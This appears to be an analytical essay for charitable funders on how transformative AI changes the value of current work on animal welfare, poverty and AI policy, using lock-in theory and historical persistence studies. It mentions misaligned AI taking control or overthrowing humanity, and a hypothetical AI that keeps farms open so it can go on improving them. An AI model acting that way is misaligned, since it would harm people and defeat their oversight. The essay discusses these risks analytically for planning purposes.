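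AI may not help alternative proteins and livestock farming equally. Young companies can adopt AI faster than firms with thousands of old barns, and researchers have spent far less effort on alternative proteins than on livestock, so there may be more left to discover. Some large meat companies may even welcome a product that bird flu can't affect. But the general claim that AI speeds up research isn't enough to show that one side will benefit more.

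Suppose there is a 32% chance that AI ends factory farming, a 48% chance that it leaves the number of hens unchanged, and a 20% chance that richer consumers double it. If a law against cages stayed in force and still worked, its f would be 0.88 (0.48 × 1 + 0.20 × 2). So a 32% chance that AI ends factory farming may only slightly reduce the value of working on the problem now.

AI might also make farms much more humane without ending them, since better conditions would cost very little relative to people's incomes. But farmers already skip many cheap improvements, so someone would probably still have to require them.

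### Where AI may help, stall or do harm in poor countries

Poverty has several causes, and AI could relieve one while making another worse. Rethink Priorities considers three that development economists emphasise.

AI offers the most hope where geography keeps countries poor. Poor tropical countries suffer from disease, heat and bad soils, and AI could bring new drugs, hardier crops and better forecasts. Weather services delivered by text message have raised crop yields by as much as 66% in parts of sub-Saharan Africa. But gains like these may improve lives without making a country rich. Mobile money in East Africa reduced poverty and helped families through bad years, but the evidence that it made the economy more productive is much weaker.

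AI could make institutions better or worse. A competent government could use it to collect taxes and detect fraud, while a repressive one could use it to watch its citizens and control what they read, which may be cheaper than winning their support with schools and clinics. Rulers have also tended to share power because they needed a productive workforce, and automation would reduce that need. Demand for the minerals in AI hardware may also enrich repressive regimes. After Myanmar's coup in 2021, unregulated rare-earth mining boomed and helped finance the regime.

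Trade is the most worrying area. Countries have most reliably escaped poverty by moving farm workers into export factories, which could compete because wages were low. If robots in rich countries can do the work for the same price, companies have less reason to build factories in poor ones. AI is also automating call-centre work and basic coding, which had looked like an alternative. Rethink Priorities concludes that AI may be best at removing the obstacles that matter least for long-run growth. That conclusion depends on institutions and trade mattering more than geography, which economists have debated for decades. The analysis also deliberately leaves out superintelligence.

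Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a call for proposals from June 2026, applies similar thinking to grants. It offers $10–30 million, a small sum compared with the foundation's commitment to GiveWell's programmes, for work on outcomes that fall short of catastrophe. Projects that simply use AI as a tool, such as a diagnostic app, don't qualify. The call describes several futures, each of which makes different present-day work more valuable. Trial sites and drug regulators matter more if cures arrive quickly, plans for sharing the gains matter more if growth explodes, and tax reform and cash support for displaced workers matter more if export jobs disappear. In a fourth future, AI designs molecules quickly but laboratory work, trials and manufacturing remain slow, so it helps to find out early which stage will be the bottleneck.

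Deworming would keep much of its benefit in that fourth future, but would add little if better drugs eliminated worms. Many of the grants that Coefficient Giving suggests would fund slow programmes that are more valuable on a short timeline, provided they are ready in time.

### "Misaligned AI will kill everyone"

Some researchers think that if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will most likely die. Someone who believes this may see little point in deworming a child to raise their earnings in 2045. This risk gives people who care about animals or the poor the same reason to worry as everyone else, because a dewormed child who dies would not live to earn more.

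But a catastrophe removes only the benefits that would have come after it, and only if it happens. If the transition kills everyone with probability p, and the later benefits are otherwise unchanged, then f is 1 − p.

With a five-year median, the slow programme from the previous section delivers on average 6.3 of its 20 units before the transition, which leaves 13.7 at risk. The programme is then worth 18.6 units if p is 10%, 13.2 if p is 50%, and 7.7 if p is 90%. Even with a two-year median, the slow programme is better than the fast one, which delivers 5 units at once, unless p is above about 85%.

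Like an AI catastrophe, a full nuclear war would destroy most of what charities achieve, yet hardly anyone proposes closing malaria clinics until that risk is gone. The philosopher Toby Ord once put the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from nuclear war. On those figures, AI deserves far more effort than nuclear war, but the AI risk reduces the expected later benefits of charity by only a tenth.

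Many bad outcomes would also leave people or animals alive. AI could help a dictator stay in power or spread factory farming to countries that have little of it now. Work against repression or cruelty might then matter more than it does today.

Humanity could survive the arrival of advanced AI with the problem still unsolved, and people who say that present work is pointless whether AI goes well or badly leave out this possibility. If there is a 10% chance of extinction, and a 32% chance that AI ends factory farming if humanity survives, there is a 61% chance that humanity survives and factory farming continues (0.90 × 0.68). For f to be close to zero, a funder has to be nearly certain that either humanity will go extinct or AI will end the problem.

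The remaining discount is modest for people who think catastrophe is unlikely and large for those who think it is nearly inevitable. The second group has good reason to prefer relief that works this year.

### "It is better to wait"

A third group expects costs, laws, technology and public opinion to change so much that today's plans will soon be out of date, but doesn't claim to know whether AI will go well or badly. *The future will be weirder than that* uses this argument to criticise proposals to prepare animal charities for AI. For example, workshops on using AI become less useful as AI becomes easier to use, and pointless once AI does the work better than the staff.

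*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) estimates at least a 20% chance that AI will show how to make competitive cultivated meat within about fifteen years. Campaigns against factory farming might then achieve two to five times as much per dollar, which works out to a return of roughly 4–40% a year from waiting to spend the money. The post compares this to buying a house, which you probably shouldn't do now if prices may be about to fall sharply.

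But the 4–40% applies only if the breakthrough happens. With a 20% chance of success and no change otherwise, a dollar's expected effect rises by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. Over ten years, that is about 2–6% a year on top of ordinary interest. This could still justify saving some money, but the case is much weaker.

The harm also continues while a funder waits. Suppose a $10 million campaign would keep a million hens out of cages each year for fifteen years, and there is a 20% chance that hen farming disappears after year five. A funder who acts now can expect 13 million hen-years of benefit, or 1.3 per dollar. One who waits five years and pays only if the farms still exist will on average spend $8 million and get 8 million hen-years, or 1.0 per dollar, because only ten of the fifteen years remain. Ignoring interest and changes in cost, waiting does more per dollar only if the chance that farming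 disappears is above 50%.

The funder may also find nobody left to pay, because campaigners take other jobs. Officials forget them, and a new team has to learn what the old one knew. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* agrees with much of this. It argues that new donors will make money less scarce, so it recommends training staff and building relationships over saving cash. It also recommends fighting bans on cultivated meat now and settling whether the meat can be halal, which matters to about two billion Muslims. In May 2025 a leading body of Islamic scholars approved it under certain conditions, but current production methods don't meet them.

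Not everything will change. Research into what makes a hen suffer should remain useful as long as there are hens. If AI is as likely to help a plan as to hurt it, uncertainty alone is no reason to drop the plan. Predictions of total upheaval have failed before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, civilisation in ruins, or a single government holding all the major weapons. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional armies still mattered after the invention of nuclear weapons. AI could prove more disruptive than nuclear weapons, but a funder shouldn't assume that it will change everything at once.

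The case for waiting is strongest when a project is expensive, hard to reverse and years from helping anyone, especially if the funder expects to learn something decisive soon. A foundation might reasonably delay building a research institute with a thirty-year plan, but it has much less reason to delay relief. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* suggests that campaigners aim more for immediate results and less for results five or more years away.

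### Applying the same tests to AI work

These arguments apply to work on AI as well as to malaria or animal projects, though people often exempt their own AI work from them. If future AI will do research far better than people, it may also do safety research far better, in which case some of today's safety research will be wasted. Laws written for current models may not fit later ones. A catastrophe would wipe out the later benefits of an AI policy institute, just as it would those of a deworming charity, unless the institute made the catastrophe less likely.

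Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives examples of AI work that depends on having time. Outreach to school and university students and backing candidates for junior political offices both seem much less valuable if the crucial moment comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035 or 2045.

Work that could change how the transition goes is a fair exception, since its value may lie in the transition itself. AI projects need evidence that they meet this test, and some projects outside AI may meet it too. A five-year fellowship to train AI policy experts doesn't qualify just because it concerns AI. If the median time to the transition is two years, there is an 82% chance that it comes before the first class graduates.

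## Judging whether today's norms and institutions would outlast the transition

Not all rules outlive the conditions that produced them, and some are dropped as soon as they become inconvenient. To choose f for a cage-free pledge or a liability law, a funder needs to know what keeps it in place now and whether that would remain after AI had transformed the economy.

### Why some early choices stick

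The usual example is the keyboard. In the early 1870s Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter because the metal arms that struck the paper kept jamming. The resulting QWERTY layout won out even though the United States had only about 5,000 machines with it in 1880 and newer designs soon got rid of the jamming. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces its victory to touch typing, which people learned on QWERTY from the start. Firms bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and new typists learned it because firms had the machines. Typists' habits were harder to change than the keys, which manufacturers could rearrange cheaply.

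David calls a sequence of events path-dependent when the outcome depends heavily on events long past, including accidents. He says QWERTY became locked in because the parts of the system had to fit together, the system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and the investment in training was hard to undo.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983) turned the idea into a model. People arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Puffert, an economic historian, gives a numerical version. At the start, people get 10 units of value from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, and every ten users add one unit to a technology's value. Once A leads by more than 20 users, even people who prefer B choose A, and B never recovers.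 Until then the lead changes at random, and it takes about 440 adoptions on average to grow that large. Nobody can predict which technology will win, and it need not be the better one. Once it has won, a small subsidy for the other no longer helps.

Even when nobody can predict the outcome of a path-dependent process, people can still influence it. An early push has much more effect than a late one, though it guarantees nothing. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, describes an urn that starts with one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final share of red could be almost anything, but it averages one half. Adding a red ball before the first draw raises the average to two-thirds. Adding one when the urn already holds fifty of each raises it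 only to 50.5%.

Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this. New institutions are expensive to set up, people learn to work with them, and each person's best choice depends on what others do or are expected to do. Legislators who fear that their rivals will return to power also write laws that are hard to repeal. The downsides of a reform usually come before the next election, while most of the benefits come after it. In 1981, for example, Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, refused to spend political capital on a pension shortfall because it would be somebody else's problem in 2010.

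The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that bad standards often survive like this. They cite studies in which the main rival to QWERTY was only 2–6% more efficient, and they argue that anyone who owns a better technology can sell it cheaply at first and profit later. Puffert replies that people often can't tell early on which option will turn out better. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is weaker still for laws, since nobody can patent a better institution and profit from it. But governments can sometimes force a switch. Pierson mentions Britain's move to the metric system, where the main difficulty was getting everyone to change at once.

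Much of this stickiness comes from what people have already learned to do. QWERTY outlasted typewriters with metal arms because typists already knew the layout, but it would hardly last if people stopped typing. Similarly, a company that has trained hundreds of staff to comply with a rule has a reason to keep it, but that reason would disappear if AI could redesign the company's compliance system in an afternoon. Evidence of path dependence in ordinary times therefore supports a high f only if whatever makes change difficult would also survive the transition.

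### How AI could fix arrangements in place

AI might also make some arrangements far more durable than any in the past. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if an extremely well-informed observer would have been notably uncertain about its long-run outcome before then, but would see far fewer outcomes as likely afterwards. Human extinction would qualify, as would an event after which every powerful actor held values from a narrow range and was very unlikely to adopt others.

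"AGI and Lock-In" argues that AGI would make extreme lock-in feasible. First, it could preserve complicated values without loss. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about cloning, but a stored AI could keep answering new questions, and digital error correction could keep the copy accurate for millions of years. Second, AI could carry out those values faithfully. Human soldiers and officials have aims of their own, whereas an institution could staff itself with AI systems and consult a fresh copy of the stored AI whenever it suspected that their values had drifted. Third, if most of the world's military and economic powers backed such an institution, nobody on Earth could overthrow it.

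The second step is the least certain, because it assumes that people learn to align AI reliably. If they don't, *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that misaligned systems will probably end up in control. The paper also deals mainly with what is feasible, and acknowledges that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they could never change.

MacAskill goes further, and thinks it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will have extremely lasting effects. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), his essay on the subject, describes several mechanisms:

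- Rulers could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and give that AGI control over military and police robots.
- Leaders could live indefinitely, either through medicine or as digital copies. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who copies himself into every post in the army and the police.
- People could design the beings that come after them. Citizens made to love their government would not need watching.
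- People could edit their own minds, so that a believer might choose never to doubt again.
- Power could become so concentrated that no rival remained to force a change.

Once scientists had discovered nearly everything, new inventions would no longer upset the established order. If star systems were also much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled one first might keep it. A government could also entrench itself in stages, using ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

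The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and their beliefs, so the motive is plausible, but they have succeeded much less often. Hitler claimed his Reich would last a thousand years, and it lasted twelve. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Immortality would therefore do little for a ruler who still had to fear coups and invasions. AI-run armies and designed citizens, neither of which has been built, would remove a more important source of change.

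In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century. He attributes more than half of that fall to causes other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity. He also sees a better than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion will start within ten years, with AI rapidly speeding up its own development.

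The one-third figure is a personal judgement, and it implies that later centuries will determine the other two-thirds of the variance. It also covers every kind of lasting change, including who rules, what they believe and how they divide up space. Even if something will be locked in, a particular rule may not be, though people who care about that rule can easily assume it will. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the transition fixes how people treat animals and, if it does, a one-in-twenty chance that a given cage law determines the result. The law then has a one-in-sixty chance of having a permanent effect.

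### Five routes into a later regime

Today's treatment of a harm could carry over past the transition in at least five ways.

AI models learn from what people have written, and companies use current models to produce some of the text that trains the next ones. A group called CaML reported that training open models on artificial text raised their scores on tests of compassion for animals, and that the effect persisted after standard further training. This is direct evidence that attitudes can pass through training data, but weaker evidence about the systems that would run a transformed economy, since companies may not use such text and later training methods may erase its influence.

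In 2023 Anthropic published the principles it used to train its Claude models. It based some of them on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948 without AI in mind. The Declaration doesn't mention animals. Some advocates now ask AI companies to write "sentient beings" where they would otherwise write "humans", and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already gives non-human welfare some recognition.

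Companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like, so the values most likely to last are the ones that hurt business least. A company loses little if its model cares about animals in the abstract, but it annoys customers if the model refuses to explain how to cook veal.

In 1985 a European Community directive made manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if nobody could prove negligence. The EU replaced it in 2024 with one that covers software, including AI. The principle survived a change of technology because lawmakers found it easier to extend a familiar rule than to invent another. But extending it to AI required working courts and legislatures, and extending it to the next regime would require them again.

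**Technical standards.** George Stephenson built early railways to the gauge he knew from horse-drawn coal wagons near Newcastle. According to Puffert, more than half of the world's railway routes now use that gauge, although engineers have usually preferred a wider one. No railway replaces all its track and trains at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones. AI has inherited old standards too. Website owners who don't want AI companies to take their work often say so in a file called robots.txt, a format devised for web crawlers in 1994. The file is only a request, which crawlers can ignore. If AI agents come to rely on formats that give people no way to refuse, adding one later could be expensive. But AI could also make it much cheaper to convert from one standard to another.

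A norm may also outlast the transition if the people who hold power at the time share it. The American founders put liberal principles into a constitution, and their country later became the most powerful in the world. MacAskill suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those principles, the founders will have influenced the very long run. Power can override the other ways a norm might last, since whoever controls the most powerful AI can retrain it, ignore the courts and replace the standards. For someone working on a present-day harm, getting influential people to care about it may therefore matter more than preserving any particular rule.

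The same routes can preserve bad arrangements. The US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy surplus farm products, which helps keep livestock farming profitable when demand falls. If an automated government continued these purchases, it could keep livestock farms going after people stopped wanting the meat.

### The case that almost nothing carries over

One objection is Tarsney's worry that later events may cancel whatever we achieve, and it applies to rules and institutions too. People who share this worry often make an exception for extinction, which is permanent.

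MacAskill answers by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. Past societies kept changing partly because rulers died, children disagreed with their parents and inventions upset the balance of power, and AI could end all of these. He also questions the exception for extinction. He thinks that if humans died out, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually, and that even if none did, there would be about a 50% chance of aliens settling our part of space. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who lives in our part of space, and its long-run value would be perhaps 75% lower than it looks. An AI that overthrew humanity would probably build a civilisation too. Anyone who wants to prevent that for the sake of the far future must believe that some civilisations are predictably better than others, which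 undermines the claim that we can predict nothing except extinction.

This reply succeeds against people who accept the exception, but it doesn't show that lasting effects are predictable. Immortal rulers might entrench their prejudices, or they might learn from mistakes that mortals have to repeat. A reader of MacAskill's summary objected that several undying institutions with conflicting values could compete forever, and natural selection would then shape the outcome more than anyone's original intentions. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that this selection would be weak if AI systems were equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals, but nobody knows whether they would be.

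A second objection, which matters more to most funders, concerns the next twenty years. Its proponents argue that most of the ways people now try to bring about change will stop working during the transition. For example, a promise by McDonald's to buy only cage-free eggs might have no effect afterward, because McDonald's might not exist, people might not eat eggs, or farms might have found something more profitable than cages. Companies have already used a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon such promises, and the end of paid human work would give them a much stronger excuse.

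On this view, a funder should count almost none of a project's benefits after the transition unless there is a specific reason to expect them to continue. A rough allowance for AI reduced one estimate of the median useful life of animal-welfare commitments in Poland from 37 years to nine.

The proponents add that enormous stakes don't justify acting on a vague hope, because an intervention whose effects outlast the transition could easily do harm afterwards. An AI trained to improve the lives of farmed animals might keep farms open so that it could go on improving them. A law protecting every creature's genes from alteration might prevent farmers from breeding animals that feel less pain. The proponents make an exception for work against bad lock-ins, such as a treaty guaranteeing that "historical practices" may continue, though they know of few concrete opportunities.

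Defenders of cage-free campaigns reply that this goes too far. People who grew up with McDonald's will still be alive ten years after the transition, and their tastes may not have changed much. A company that replaced all its staff with robots would have no obvious reason to bring back cages.

The sceptics are right to put the burden of proof on campaigners and ask for a specific link, because it is easy to invent a story in which almost any project survives. But the lack of a proven link doesn't justify an f of exactly zero, which would require either near-certainty that the rule will stop working or an equal chance that it will help and harm. A cage-free pledge has some chance of surviving and would rarely make hens worse off, so a low f is a better estimate than zero. For vaguer projects, such as giving future AI "better values", a funder may be unable to say whether the effect would be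 good or bad, so zero is easier to defend.

### Assigning a value to f

Four questions produce a rough estimate:

1. Would the harm still exist after the transition?
2. If so, would anyone still obey or enforce the rule? The answer should name who would do it, why, and by which route the rule would reach them. If nobody can name a route, the probability should be no more than about 10%.
3. If so, would the rule still improve matters? It might have become useless, or someone else might have solved the problem without it. If it could do harm, the funder should subtract that.
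4. How large would the benefit then be, compared with what it would have been without a transition?

Multiplying the first three answers gives the chance that the rule still helps, and the fourth adjusts for scale. An f below 0.2 is low, 0.2 to 0.7 is medium, and above 0.7 is high.

The figures in both columns below are invented, except the pledge's 61%, which is the earlier estimate of the chance that humanity survives and factory farming continues. The statute is a law that makes AI developers pay when their products injure people. Its 90% assumes a 10% chance of extinction.

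| Question | Cage-free pledge | AI liability statute |
|---|---|---|
| Harm still exists | 61% | 90% |
| Someone still obeys or enforces the rule | 30% | 50% |
| Rule still makes a difference | 50% | 40% |
| Size of the benefit if it does | 1 | 3 |
| f | 0.09 | 0.54 |

A company keeps a cage-free pledge mainly because campaigners, customers and competitors would notice if it didn't, and all three might be gone or distracted once transformative AI arrives. The pledge might also survive but make no difference, because customers would be richer and would pay for cage-free eggs anyway.

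People with very different expectations still get a low f. One sceptic's probabilities imply at most a 6% chance, given AGI, that McDonald's survives and people still want what it sells. A defender might put the chance at 25%, by treating four futures as equally likely: one with no physical humans, one with entirely different food, one in which McDonald's has failed and one in which it carries on. Halving each figure, to allow for the chance that the pledge makes no difference, gives an f of at most 0.03 for the sceptic and about 0.13 for the defender.

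If turning the pledge into law doubled the chance of enforcement to 60%, f would rise to 0.18. Campaigners who expect a transition soon therefore have a reason to treat pledges as a step towards legislation, provided they can get it passed in time.

The harm the statute addresses is likely to grow because a transformed economy would contain far more AI, which is why the benefit is three times as large if the statute still works. Courts and lawyers would also have experience with it, and legislators could extend it as they extended the 1985 directive. But a law designed for a person suing a chatbot company may not suit a world in which AI systems trade with one another and no human understands the transaction. Governments might also have passed a better law by then.

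Most of the uncertainty is about whether governments could still control AI companies. If the companies became too strong for the courts to control, the chance of the statute being enforced might be 10%, and f would be 0.11. If governments stayed in charge, the chance might be 80%, and f would be 0.86. Two funders with the same timeline could therefore disagree completely about the statute if only one of them expects governments to stay in control.

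The same calculation applies to a law that shields AI developers from lawsuits. Such a law might last even longer than the liability statute, because the companies it protects would have the motive and the money to defend it. A funder who gives the statute a high f because laws are hard to repeal should also worry about the shield law, and may do as much good by helping to defeat it.

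## What history shows about how long norms and laws last

The chances of enforcement given for the cage-free pledge and the liability statute were guesses, but a funder can check such guesses against what happened to earlier norms and laws. Economists have reported effects that lasted for centuries, although critics dispute the statistics. The evidence about ordinary American laws is firmer, and there are a few cases in which a new technology arrived while an old rule was in force.

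### Slavery, forced labour and pogroms

In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) asked whether the slave trade, which ended about a century ago, still affects how much Africans trust one another. By the trade's later years, people were tricking and kidnapping their own neighbours. Relatives or friends had sold almost 20% of the 144 former slaves whom a missionary interviewed in Sierra Leone in the 1840s. Suspicion was sensible in such conditions, and parents may have passed it on to their children.

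Nunn and Wantchekon used a 2005 survey in which about 20,000 people in 17 African countries rated how much they trusted their relatives, neighbours and others, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). They estimated how many slaves traders had taken from each of 185 ethnic groups, relative to the size of the group's land. They then compared people within the same country, allowing for age, education, occupation and religion. When a group's losses were one standard deviation higher, its members' trust was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower. For trust in neighbours, that is about 0.15 points on the 0-to-3 scale.

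The slave trade accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours, by Nunn and Wantchekon's own figures.

Groups that were already suspicious might have sold more people, so Nunn and Wantchekon also used distance from the coast to test whether the slave trade caused the mistrust. Traders took fewer slaves from inland groups, and people from those groups are more trusting today. In samples from Asia and Europe, people farther from the coast were not more trusting. A group's own history also mattered at least twice as much as the history of the place where its members now live, which suggests that families carried the mistrust with them when they moved. Berggreen-Clausen and Gokmen found that the effect comes mostly from areas suited to the disease that tsetse flies spread.

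From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish authorities made more than 200 communities in Peru and Bolivia send one-seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines, under a forced-labour system called the mita. Communities just outside the mita's boundary sent nobody. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) compared modern districts on either side of the boundary, along a stretch of the Andes where altitude and ethnic make-up hardly differed. Households on the mita side consumed about 25% less, and the proportion of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher.

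Dell's explanation is partly about roads. Spain kept large estates out of the mita districts so the estates wouldn't compete for workers. Elsewhere, landowners used their political connections to get roads built, and small farmers still use those roads to reach markets.

The example that spans the longest time comes from Germany. When the Black Death arrived in 1348, many towns blamed their Jewish residents and murdered them, while others did not. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth compared almost 400 towns that had Jewish communities both then and between the world wars. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times more likely in towns that had burned Jews in the fourteenth century, and the Nazi Party's share of the 1928 vote was about one and a half times as large there. The medieval pogroms also predicted letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer* and attacks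 on synagogues.

Historians have challenged the Peruvian result. Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The arm of history is long, but not always strong*, traced 500 indigenous settlements from the 1570s onwards. Places subject to forced labour lost more people than others during the first century but then recovered, and the effects had mostly disappeared before colonial rule ended. They found no lasting difference in literacy, roads or night-time lighting. They also found no clean boundary between places that sent workers and places that didn't. Colonial provinces moved with their people, so the two kinds of place were intermingled, and Dell's map puts some on the wrong side. They report that Dell disagrees with their interpretation.

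Abad and Maurer's history describes how a coercive system decayed while it was still law, which is useful even to someone who prefers Dell's map. Communities paid silver instead of sending workers, or refused to send anyone. Settlers who wanted workers offered wages. Many people moved to new communities because doing so exempted them from the draft. When Spain abolished the mita in 1812, it already had little practical effect.

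Trade and immigration also seem to have weakened the legacy of medieval antisemitism in Germany, since Voigtländer and Voth found that it persisted less in cities with a lot of either. If newcomers and new employers weaken old norms, a transition that reorganised the whole economy could weaken them much faster, unless someone used AI to entrench them.

Even a legacy that survives may be easy to reduce. Agüero and Campanario (2023) accept that the mita's effect is real and find that it grew over the past two decades, but that the cash transfers Peru began giving its poorest households in that period eliminated it among the youngest and poorest. Two centuries of persistence would therefore be a poor reason to think a harm is permanent.

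### Chance patterns on a map

Kelly argues in *The standard errors of persistence* that many findings of this sort could be accidents of geography, because nearby places resemble one another in wealth, climate, religion and much else. If the north of a country happened to have both more medieval pogroms and more Nazi voters, the two would correlate across hundreds of towns even if one had no effect on the other.

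Economists usually judge a result by its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If the observations are independent and there is no real effect, the t-statistic is larger than 2 only about 5% of the time. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, placed 250 imaginary towns on a map and gave each two unrelated random scores, but made neighbouring towns tend to have similar ones. With the usual method, 38% of the t-statistics were larger than 2, and 8% were larger than 4. Neighbouring towns were so alike that the 250 towns gave about as much information about the average as 12 independent towns would.

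Conley and Kelly then retested one main result from each of 30 well-known studies. They allowed for smooth trends across the map and treated a few large regions, usually four, as the independent observations. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level. The p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect:

| Study | Result retested | Original p-value | p-value after correction |
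|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn and Wantchekon | Trust in neighbours | Below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Dell | Household consumption | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| Voigtländer and Voth | Nazi share of the vote | 0.012 | 0.07 |

The effects may be smaller as well as less certain. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly made simpler corrections for trends in 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

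Nunn and Wantchekon have a partial defence. They had already corrected for resemblance between neighbouring places, using a method Conley published in 1999, and their margins of error hardly changed. But in Conley and Kelly's simulations, that correction is too weak when places far apart still resemble each other.

Defenders of the other two studies can point to results that Conley and Kelly didn't retest. Dell's finding on stunted growth uses about four times as many districts as the one on consumption, and Voigtländer and Voth also have evidence from the attacks of the 1920s. The new test would also miss many real effects of moderate size, because with four regions it requires a t-statistic above 3.2 instead of about 2. Its results also depend on how many regions it uses. Dell's p-value falls from 0.19 with three regions to 0.06 with five.

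Conley and Kelly think the data can't show whether history's effects are overwhelming or trivial, and they don't claim that the legacies are imaginary. A funder who had treated these studies as proof that norms last for centuries should become much less confident, but has no reason to conclude that norms disappear quickly.

The cases that get studied are also a biased sample. Researchers look for legacies where they suspect them, and seldom study the many institutions that vanished without trace. Dramatic results are also easier to publish than null results. If neighbouring places were as alike as in the simulation, a researcher who tested ten unrelated historical events could expect about four to pass the usual test. Even a flawless set of famous examples would show only that some effects can last, and a funder needs to know what proportion do.

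### Laws that barely passed

Close referendums offer a way to estimate that proportion because the data include measures that failed. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 policies that American states had voted on since 1900 and that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that gets 51% of the vote probably has similar support, opponents and prospects to one that gets 49%. So if far more of the measures that narrowly passed are in force decades later, the vote itself probably caused the difference.

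A century after the vote, just under 80% of the measures that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed measures passed within a few decades, but the gap hardly closed after that. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) observed some campaigners trying again after a defeat. Places that narrowly rejected a land-conservation measure went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums.

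Freitas-Groff found that policies that narrowly passed were more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force than those that narrowly failed, whether measured 20, 40 or 100 years after the vote. On average, winning a close vote gives a state at least 40 more years of the policy over the following century. Charities that evaluate campaigns have often assumed about five years. The gap was similar across topics and political leanings, and trivial laws lasted no longer than important ones. The pattern was similar in a smaller set of laws from Congress and referendums abroad.

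The best explanation seems to be that people stop paying attention. A referendum usually happens when interest in an issue is unusually high. Interest then falls, and nobody bothers to repeal a policy that passed or revive one that failed. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters came to like a policy because they had lived with it. Policies that directly affected more people, or that had more news coverage before the vote, were less persistent.

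These numbers don't apply equally to every campaign. For proposals with more than 55% support, the effect after a century is about a quarter smaller, since a popular measure would probably have passed eventually. Failed bills in Congress often return in a weaker form, so a defeat matters less than it seems. But a charity that raises an issue nobody else would have raised may achieve more than the 40 points, because the failed proposals in the data usually had supporters who would try again. There is no comparable estimate for company promises such as cage-free pledges, though Freitas-Groff guesses that they fade faster than laws.

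A funder should use the referendum results to estimate N, the benefit without a transition, because they come from a century that had none. They are much weaker evidence about f, the share of the benefit retained after a transition. Suppose a law produces 1 unit of benefit a year, and the median date for the transition is five years away. If f is 0, extending the law's ordinary life from five years to 40 only doubles its value, from 3.4 units to 6.7, because the transition will probably come long before the fortieth year. If f is 0.5, the same extension raises the value from 4.2 to 23.3. Evidence that laws last a long time therefore matters most to people who already expect the laws' benefits to survive the transition.

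About half of the surviving winners would have become law anyway. A funder who has already reduced N for that reason shouldn't reduce f too, because that would count the same thing twice.

If laws last because people forget about them, their fate in a transition depends partly on who starts thinking about them again. A law on hen cages might go unnoticed while legislators dealt with mass unemployment, but a law on what AI developers owe the people they injure would be central to the debate, so the referendum results probably overstate its chances of lasting. Technology can also make a law pointless. When Freitas-Groff left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, the estimated effect of passing a law grew, because legislators often repeal such laws.

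### Rules that met a new technology

Transformative AI is usually measured against the industrial revolution, so the laws that governed English workers before the factories are an obvious comparison. A 1563 statute required people to serve a seven-year apprenticeship before practising a trade. It also required magistrates to set wages and allowed them to jail workers who left before their term ended.

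The apprenticeship rule was still law when Adam Smith described it in *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, but judges applied it only to trades that had existed in 1563. The rule covered wheel-making but not coach-making, which was a newer trade, so a coach-maker couldn't make wheels for his own coaches, although a wheelwright could make coaches. The law also didn't cover many of the new industries of Manchester and Birmingham. Parliament repealed the wage rules in 1813 and the apprenticeship rules a year later, after both had been weakening for decades.

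Employers kept the power to have workers punished for leaving. Parliament renewed that power in 1823, and leaving remained a criminal matter until 1875. *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2013) found that prosecutions rose when the textile, iron and coal industries were booming and workers could most easily have found better pay elsewhere.

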